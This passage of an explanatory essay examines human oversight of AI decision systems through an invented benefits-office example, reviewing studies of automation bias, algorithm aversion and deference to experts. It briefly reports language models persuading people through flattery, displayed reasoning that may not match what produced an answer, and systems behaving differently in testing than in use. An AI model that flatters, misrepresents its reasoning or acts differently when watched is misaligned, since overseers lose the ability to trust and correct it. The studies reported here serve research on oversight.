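| | Harm if *k* = 1 | Harm if *k* = 2.4 | Harm if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 100 | 240 | 400 |
| Suspicious caseworker | 130 | 186 | 250 |
| Trusting caseworker | 88 | 186 | 298 |

If missing an error is four times as bad as overriding a correct output, the office should prefer the suspicious caseworker, even though she gets fewer decisions right than the system would by itself. The best criterion also changes to overriding when the evidence is at least 9/4, or 2.25, times as typical of a wrong output as of a right one, which is almost exactly the criterion she already uses.

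In some work, missing an error is clearly worse than raising a false alarm. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* considers software that checks whether a pharmacy has dispensed the right pills. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could send a patient home with the wrong medicine, so it makes sense for the software to flag possible errors readily.

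The benefits office is a harder case, because a missed error and a spoiled right output both leave an applicant with a wrong decision. One does more harm than the other only if the wrong decisions are of different kinds. When the caseworker reviews refusals, a missed error leaves someone without income he is entitled to, and a spoiled right output pays someone who is not entitled. Many people would consider the first more than 2.4 times as bad. When she reviews approvals, it is the spoiled right output that takes benefits away from someone who should have them, and a suspicious caseworker will produce more of these. The agency might reasonably want her to trust the system less when it refuses people than when it approves them, even if it is equally accurate at both.

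Calibrated trust does not determine when to override a system, since two caseworkers may both know its error rate and still disagree. Someone has to decide how many wrongful payments the office should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, and no experiment can determine that number. Langer and colleagues point out that if the overseer is looking for unfairness, someone must also choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs she correctly detects.

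### Whether people improve on the system

The example of the two caseworkers is invented, so it isn't evidence of whether real overseers tend to raise or lower a system's accuracy. The best evidence comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured effect sizes with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

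People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than people, but beat both by 0.46 when people were better. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, it fell short of the better of the two by 0.27. The benefits office has such a task and a system that is better than its caseworker, so on this evidence we should expect her to bring the total below 900.

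One group of researchers used the same interface for several tasks, which makes the results easier to compare. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI's answer. This would be a difference in sensitivity, but it remains a hypothesis, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the people judging hotel reviews had poor sensitivity or a badly placed criterion.

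The results behind the average also differed widely between experiments, and many of these differences remain unexplained. The average covers only the kinds of performance the researchers chose to measure. A team that scored below the AI might still have been preferable if the errors it caught were much worse than those it introduced.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result is based on the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The loss is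 larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that combinations have become worse. The automation is another reason for caution, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

The new analysis also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which the earlier analysis had not found. This does not show that explanations helped anyone spot errors, because the caseworker could raise her correct decisions from 800 to 900 by following the system every time.

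An overseer has less to contribute when a system is very reliable. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites two findings from Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025), who studied why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. The first is that people have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced. The second is that when a system is better than the person overseeing it, their joint decisions may be slightly better than the person's own but tend to be less accurate than the system's.

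Signal detection theory suggests why the same habits of oversight can help with one system and do harm with a better one. Suppose the vendor improves the benefits system until it gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, and the trusting caseworker still catches 30 per cent of its errors and overrides 2 per cent of its right outputs. She now corrects 3 decisions and wrongly overrides about 20, so the number of right decisions falls to 973. If all mistakes counted equally, her habits would do harm at any error rate below about 6 per cent. Given her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, she would do best to override fewer than one output in 1,000, which is hard to distinguish from having no overseer.

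An agency could instead divide the work, so that the caseworker decides only what the system cannot. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, that answer stands, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice to the proposed set has raised accuracy. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments. In the benefits office, the caseworker would receive only the files for which the system's set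 included both yes and no. She would have more time for each of them, but she would never see the files for which the system's only proposed answer was wrong.

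## Too much trust and too little: what experiments show

Experiments have found people following wrong advice from machines and rejecting right advice, and sometimes the same people do both.

### Names for too much trust

Over-trust is an attitude that a caseworker can have before anything goes wrong, whereas the terms in the table below describe what people do. Mosier and Skitka (1996), in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*, used "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of searching carefully for information oneself. This habit can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt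 them.

| Term | What it means | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Following a wrong output despite evidence against it | She approves a refusal although a payslip in the file contradicts it |
| Error of omission | Missing a problem because the system did not point it out | The system usually flags conflicting income records, but it misses one conflict and so does she |
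| Complacency | Checking a system too little, usually because it seems reliable | She stops opening the files |
| Learned carelessness | Complacency that grows because skipped checks have no visible consequences | Nobody complains about the first 50 files she skips, so she skips more |

In a 1998 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, which is an error of commission. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. Overseers' accounts of how they would respond may therefore not predict their actions.

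Complacency is harder to observe because it doesn't always cause errors. If the caseworker stops opening files in a week when every output is right, her results will be perfect. Researchers therefore have to record what people look at as well as what they decide. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people are doing other tasks at the same time. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

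*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* uses the terms differently, with "automation bias" meaning accepting an AI system's false alarms and "automation complacency" meaning accepting its false reassurances. Under those definitions, a doctor who lets the AI's false all-clear overrule her own opinion is complacent, even if she examined the scan thoroughly.

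A more reliable system gives people more reason to stop checking its work. Lisanne Bainbridge described related problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Automating most of a job leaves operators with the parts that designers could not automate and the tiring work of monitoring the rest. Because they no longer do the job every day, they lose the skills they need when the automation fails. They may therefore need more training than before. The caseworker's 80 per cent accuracy probably comes from years of deciding claims herself. If she spends the next five years signing the system's decisions, she may become less able to spot its mistakes, and a successor who has never decided a claim may be even worse at it.

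### Is following a good system a bias?

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, although the word "bias" suggests faulty reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) calls this a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI. In the benefits office, the system is right on 180 of the 260 files where it and the caseworker disagree. Following it on all 260 would be sensible, but she would give up 80 correct answers of her own. An investigator who examined only those 80 files would see what looked like severe automation bias.

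Moray and Inagaki similarly argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal observer would, and that even an ideal observer will miss some failures. A missed error therefore does not prove that anyone was careless.

To show that the overseer is biased, researchers need to compare her with a standard, such as the response criterion that would maximize her correct decisions. If a payslip is strong enough evidence to meet that criterion and she ignores it, she has made a mistake, whatever the system's record.

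Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction from one or the other, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be deference to advice in general. If so, replacing the system with a human adviser would not reduce that deference.

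### Radiologists and a rescue robot

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on a standard breast imaging scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

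| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

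However, the radiologists also departed from correct suggestions, giving the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms where the system was right. If the rates in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62 per cent of them correctly and the very experienced group about 71 per cent. Accepting every suggestion would have produced the correct rating for 70 per cent. Most of the radiologists would have done better on these mammograms by always following the system, even though following it caused their most striking errors.

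*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the radiologists thought it was a newly developed product. They might also lose confidence over months of use in a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Because they saw an AI suggestion for every mammogram, the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one.

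*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that made that comparison. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63 per cent of the time without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, but the pattern agrees with the mammography results. It also makes Bainbridge's worry more serious, because people may need to work without the machine to gain the experience that protects them.

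People may follow a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it perform poorly. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

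The participants may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, or that a robot in a burning building had been built for emergencies. They also made only one decision, under pressure. The experiment is evidence that one bad experience may not break trust in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that a caseworker would keep trusting a poor system at her desk.

### Advice from language models

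Older decision aids typically gave a label or a number, whereas a large language model can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to such arguments over repeated conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each question had two possible answers, and most people found the questions hard. Average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47 per cent. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their answer after each discussion.

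Over the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with a third group. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the always-right model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 per cent.

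Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the start and did so less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. When the researchers compared language models with human advisers, the models persuaded participants 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent. This differs from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's result, but their participants saw equivalent predictions from both sources, whereas the models' arguments here may have been better than the humans'. Across the experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

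Feedback helped participants judge the adviser, but there is less evidence that anything helped them judge its arguments. Arguing for the truth gave the models an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their first answers. A caseworker without feedback could be in a similar position if the system explained each refusal in fluent prose. She might learn about a wrongful refusal if the applicant appealed, but she wouldn't hear about applicants who gave up.

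*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that advice may also make people less willing to leave a question open, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This would matter in an office where the best response to a confusing file is to ask the applicant for another document. The paper also describes work by Shaw and Nave (2026) on what they call "cognitive surrender". People who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

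*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians, too, showed significant automation bias when a current language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of it in a trial with real patients. The researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. It is weaker evidence that the physicians would have caught the chatbot's mistakes, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly proposed what the physicians would have written anyway.

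### Rejecting good advice

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite failure. Participants chose whether to base forecasts, such as how well business students would do, on a statistical model or on human judgement, and earned more money for better forecasts. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. They seemed to tolerate mistakes more readily from a person than from a model.

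According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, later research found that algorithm aversion varies with the task, people's expertise and their experience of errors, and that letting people make even small changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduces it. Non-experts may even prefer an algorithm's advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm appreciation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found reports of clinicians accepting wrong recommendations, but also of their trust collapsing after an error even though the system was performing within expected limits.

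If the caseworker checks a system's output on 50 files and the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she should expect about five errors. By Dietvorst and colleagues' account, these could put her off using the system even though it makes half as many mistakes as she does.

Under-reliance can do more damage than over-reliance. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in brain scans. Each person reviewed the same 50 cases in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice lowered their diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did, and under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty. The balance depends on how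 often the advice is right, so this result does not show that under-reliance is generally worse. When a system is usually right, people have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

People can also distrust AI and still be misled by it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Yet inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse regardless of the source they believed it had. So if an agency's caseworkers complain about an AI system, that doesn't show they are resisting its errors.

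Professionals may also combine advice with their own knowledge incorrectly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs according to the rules of probability (2023 working paper; abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and overlooked that both could be responding to the same evidence. If an ambiguous shadow on a scan misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than two independent judgments would be. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would be best to assign most cases either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

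People who use language models can leave similar gains unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians, whose results are summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have rejected good answers or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. Models have improved considerably since the trial, so the gap could now be larger, although more persuasive models might also be harder to ignore.

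### Do overseers stop discrimination?

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed arithmetic task and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" systems considered gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" systems did not use this information.

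In 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some received advice from a generic AI system, some received advice from a fair one, and some received no advice. All participants saw six characteristics of each applicant, including education, income and an interview score, and earned money according to how an applicant they had chosen had actually performed. The researchers told participants who received advice whether their system took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic systems that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

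Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared among those who used a fair system. Those who used a generic system discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The professionals followed the generic systems as readily as the fair ones, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

The professionals did not follow either kind very closely. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more money by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a group can ignore most of a system's advice and still take on part of its bias, because even a slight influence in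 a consistent direction changes who gets jobs and loans.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals' preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices, but no more with a system's advice than without it. This only partly supports the researchers' further claim that the professionals overrode the fair systems to favour the applicants they preferred. The experiment shows that people added their own biases to the system's, but gives little sign that the AI made them freer to act on those biases.

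Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested more directly for selective use of advice. In their second experiment, with 904 people, they found that participants followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In their third, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they did not find this pattern. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, the civil servants' caution may not last, and the result is weak evidence about how officials would behave in a country without a recent scandal.

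A University of Washington experiment found that people's hiring choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants may have been readier to accept the AI's suggestion than a caseworker would be if the file clearly contradicted it.

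Overseers sometimes do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline who decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate, using a computer program that scores the risk to the child. A technical fault had made the program show some scores that differed from the ones it was designed to give, and the researchers could later compare the two. Staff were less likely to follow the miscalculated scores than the correct ones, even when departing from a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The miscalculated scores were not necessarily wrong about the child. But staff could not see which scores were miscalculated and still followed them less often, so they were not overriding at random.

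The hotline staff may have succeeded because they heard what callers said and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only characteristics that the generic systems had also used. They could weigh these differently, but they had no other facts to challenge a recommendation with. If this explanation is right, the caseworker needs information the system has not used, such as what she learns from talking to the applicant, more than she needs an instruction to think independently.

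### What the remedies change

Warnings are the easiest remedy for too much trust. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly but always mislabelled the 10 in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. Students told beforehand that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of these 10 images. Those told that 80 per cent were correct misclassified 20 per cent, and those given no information misclassified 29 per cent. All three groups made few mistakes on the images that the AI labelled correctly.

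The warning therefore seems to have helped the students reject wrong advice without making them reject more of the correct advice, which would be a gain in sensitivity. The evidence is limited, though. Students who read about the errors did significantly better than those given no information, but only in the second half of the assisted task, and the difference between the two wordings was not significant. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and mistaken also reduced errors. In a third, with 243 people, those who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

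Two other results suggest that accurate information may not be enough. The students with no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true 17 per cent than either of the other groups, yet they followed its mistakes most often. People who oversee a biased system may also learn to make the same mistakes. After the AI was switched off, these students still misclassified 19 per cent of the images it used to get wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the mirror-image samples, which had 60 per cent dark cells.

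A warning probably worked here because the students could check the answer by looking again. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the warning about discrimination did not make professionals follow the generic systems less than the fair ones. In TRR 318's work, calls for scepticism tended to worsen performance. A caseworker who is warned but cannot tell which refusals are wrong can only become more suspicious of all of them.

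Explanations have had mixed effects. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Giving them image-based explanations did not reduce this loss significantly. In the brain-scan experiment, by contrast, marks on the scan made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on harder cases with bleeding. The marks may have helped them see more, since radiologists can check the marked spot for blood, but they could also have improved just by agreeing more often with advice that was mostly right.

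Training with seeded errors exposes people to deliberate failures before they use the system. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who operated a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training later looked at more of the information needed to check its advice. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. It could therefore raise the sensitivity of a caseworker who had been skipping files, but it would not by itself teach her to recognise a wrongful refusal.

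For that, she would probably also need to learn the right answers. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that exposure to errors has little effect when nobody points them out, since their participants kept trusting an assistant that was wrong every time. Even with feedback, participants mainly learned how far to trust the assistant, which is a different skill from telling its true claims from its false ones. An agency that plants errors in practice files also has to avoid misleading its caseworkers about how often the system fails. If 30 per cent of the practice files contain errors when the real figure is 10 per cent, caseworkers may start work with too little trust in the system.

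Another proposal is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's output. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of initially withholding AI advice from people judging whether two photographs showed the same person. These could reduce over-reliance, but they also made under-reliance more likely, because people rejected correct advice or never saw it. Overall performance was no better or worse than when people saw the advice immediately. This suggests that withholding the advice made people less ready to accept it but no better at judging it.

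*Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals decided first and then saw the AI's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy by 2 percentage points, but they wrongly ignored it more often than they wrongly followed it. A caseworker who decides first could likewise become attached to her own answer. She would also have to read every file in full, which would take much of the time the agency bought the system to save.

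## Oversight of work that the person cannot check

So far the caseworker could read a file and form her own view of it, but for some claims she can't. Suppose the welfare office also uses the system for disability benefits, where decisions depend on brain scans she isn't trained to interpret. She can confirm that the scan has the right applicant's name on it, but not that the system has read it correctly. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem in office work, where a beginner who can't evaluate a spreadsheet built by AI has to take its results on trust.

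### Deferring to an expert

People depended on experts in this way long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that someone can reasonably believe something without having the evidence for it if she has good reasons to think that another person has good reasons to believe it. A patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis because she has grounds to think her doctor made the necessary inquiries, even if she could not follow the evidence herself. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but she must let the expert decide whether they are any good.

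This conclusion is a problem for oversight because an overseer has the power to overrule the system, but Hardwig's rational layperson does not overrule someone she acknowledges as an expert. If the system reads scans far better than the caseworker does, she will do best to let its reading stand, even when it looks odd to her.

Hardwig makes an important exception for experts who have a stake in the outcome, are lying or are covering for colleagues. A layperson may refuse to defer to them, and she can sometimes discover these problems without understanding the subject.

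He also holds that a chain of deference is sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence. He gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number, though someone on the team did. In the benefits office, the caseworker may rely on the agency, the agency on the vendor, and the vendor on test results, without anyone knowing why the system read a particular scan as it did.

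The chain could end with the system itself if a system can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours a definition by Jäger on which authority is relative to a person. Roughly, something is an authority for a person if it is much better placed than they are to find the truth on some subject, it is able and prepared to help them find it, and they correctly recognise it as such. The system could then be an authority on scans for the caseworker but not for a radiologist. The caseworker still needs some way to recognise it as one.

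### Evidence a novice can use

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree and cannot use her own opinions on the subject to choose between them. The caseworker faces this problem when the system classifies an applicant as fit for work and his doctor says he is not. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

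She will rarely be able to judge the arguments directly, because many of their premises lie outside her knowledge. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a witness can be coached to give them without having the knowledge. A language model can answer almost any objection quickly and smoothly, so its performance in an argument is a poor guide to its expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing people a model's step-by-step reasoning encourages them to see the model as intellectually superior and to defer to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the displayed reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

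Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman compares a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes and so add nothing to his word. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and suppose that expert X believes it. Expert Y's agreement is further evidence for *H* only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

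For Y's agreement to be evidence that X is right, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose the office buys a second system that, like the first, gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. The value of the systems' agreement depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Second system | Files on which the systems agree | Errors among those files | First system's errors on the other files |
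|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently | 820 | 10 | 90 |
| Repeats half of the first system's mistakes | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Copies the first system | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

If the systems are independent, the office could send the 180 disputed files to a doctor, who would see 90 of the first system's 100 errors. If the second system is a copy, there are no disputed files. So when two systems are each right 90 per cent of the time, the more often they agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Systems trained on the same records may well share mistakes. A doctor who examines the applicant forms her opinion in a different way, so her agreement is stronger evidence.

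Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. An AI system can pass an examination or receive a certificate, but *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) argues that solving problems much as people do does not make a system an expert, since expert status also involves recognition by others, deliberation and moral judgement. In practice, a medical degree is also evidence of abilities that no examination tested, because people who pass usually have them too. When a system passes the same examination, we can be less sure what else it can do.

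Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The vendor of the benefits system profits from a high accuracy figure, and the agency may save money on refusals, although the system itself gains nothing from refusing an applicant. The applicant's doctor may want to help her patient, so the caseworker could find a reason for caution on both sides.

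Some philosophers think this approach asks too much of novices. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that trying to assess experts will reliably take a person from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself calls his conclusion mixed and puts most of his hope in track records.

### What a track record supports

Goldman argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later, and can then score it. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one happens. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

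Some AI systems, such as those that forecast the weather, can build a record in this way. The benefits office has fewer chances to check its system against what happens later. If the system finds an applicant fit for work and he never gets a job, he may have been too ill to work, or he may have been fit but not hired. The office could ask doctors to reassess a sample of claims, but the caseworker would then depend on the doctors' judgment to decide how far to trust the system.

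Even an accurate record is a guide only to similar tasks and conditions. A system that has read thousands of scans from one hospital may do worse on scans from another hospital's machine. We have long experience of people, so we know roughly how a radiologist's skill carries over to a new machine, but we have much less experience with AI systems. A system may also behave differently in testing than in use.

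A system can also have a clean record despite a rare but serious fault. Suppose it has handled 300 disability claims without a serious error. A system that makes such an error in 1 per cent of claims would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing the same record, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The person overseeing the system therefore cannot use the record to confidently rule out 10 serious errors in the next 1,000 claims.

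The record may also measure approval instead of accuracy. If it counts every output the overseer approved as a "success", approvals by a caseworker who cannot read scans are not evidence that the system read the scans correctly. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured, that could make this worse over time. Developers often use people's approval to train systems, so tired overseers who approve whatever reads fluently could lead a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

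An overseer would need less from the record if the system flagged cases where she should not rely on its output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a trustworthy source must be competent and must also give inquirers a sign they can use to judge when it is reliable and when it is not. The caseworker cannot read a scan, but she could act on a warning that it is unlike those the system handles well. Someone would first have to test whether the warnings appear on the right scans.

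### Fifty steps

An overseer may understand every part of a task and still be unable to check the whole. AI agents are systems that use tools, such as databases and email, to carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose the office has an agent handle ordinary claims from start to finish. It takes 50 steps on each one, such as requesting bank records, adding up household income and looking up the rules. Each step is right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the decision, the probability that a claim comes out right is

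0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The agent would get about 605 of 1,000 claims right, compared with 900 for the original system and 800 for the caseworker alone. At each step, she would be justified in expecting the agent to be right, and her trust would be perfectly calibrated, but that would not justify trusting the finished decision. To get 900 claims right, the agent would need to be about 99.8 per cent accurate at each step.

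The result depends on both assumptions. If every step has a 1 per cent error rate, between 50 and 99 per cent of claims could be free of errors, depending on whether the errors fall on different claims or on the same few. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would also do better. The caseworker therefore cannot calculate how often claims come out right from the accuracy of the steps alone, and needs a record of finished claims.

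She could review every step before approving it, but for 1,000 claims she would have to review 50,000 steps to find about 500 errors. If she caught 60 per cent of the errors and raised no false alarms, and the agent corrected each step she rejected, the error rate would fall to 0.4 per cent per step. About 818 claims would then be correct, which is fewer than were correct under the original system without her.

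*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. An office that judged reliability by single steps could relax its approvals too early, because an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right looks reliable but is more likely to make an error somewhere in a long chain.

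### How people oversee agents

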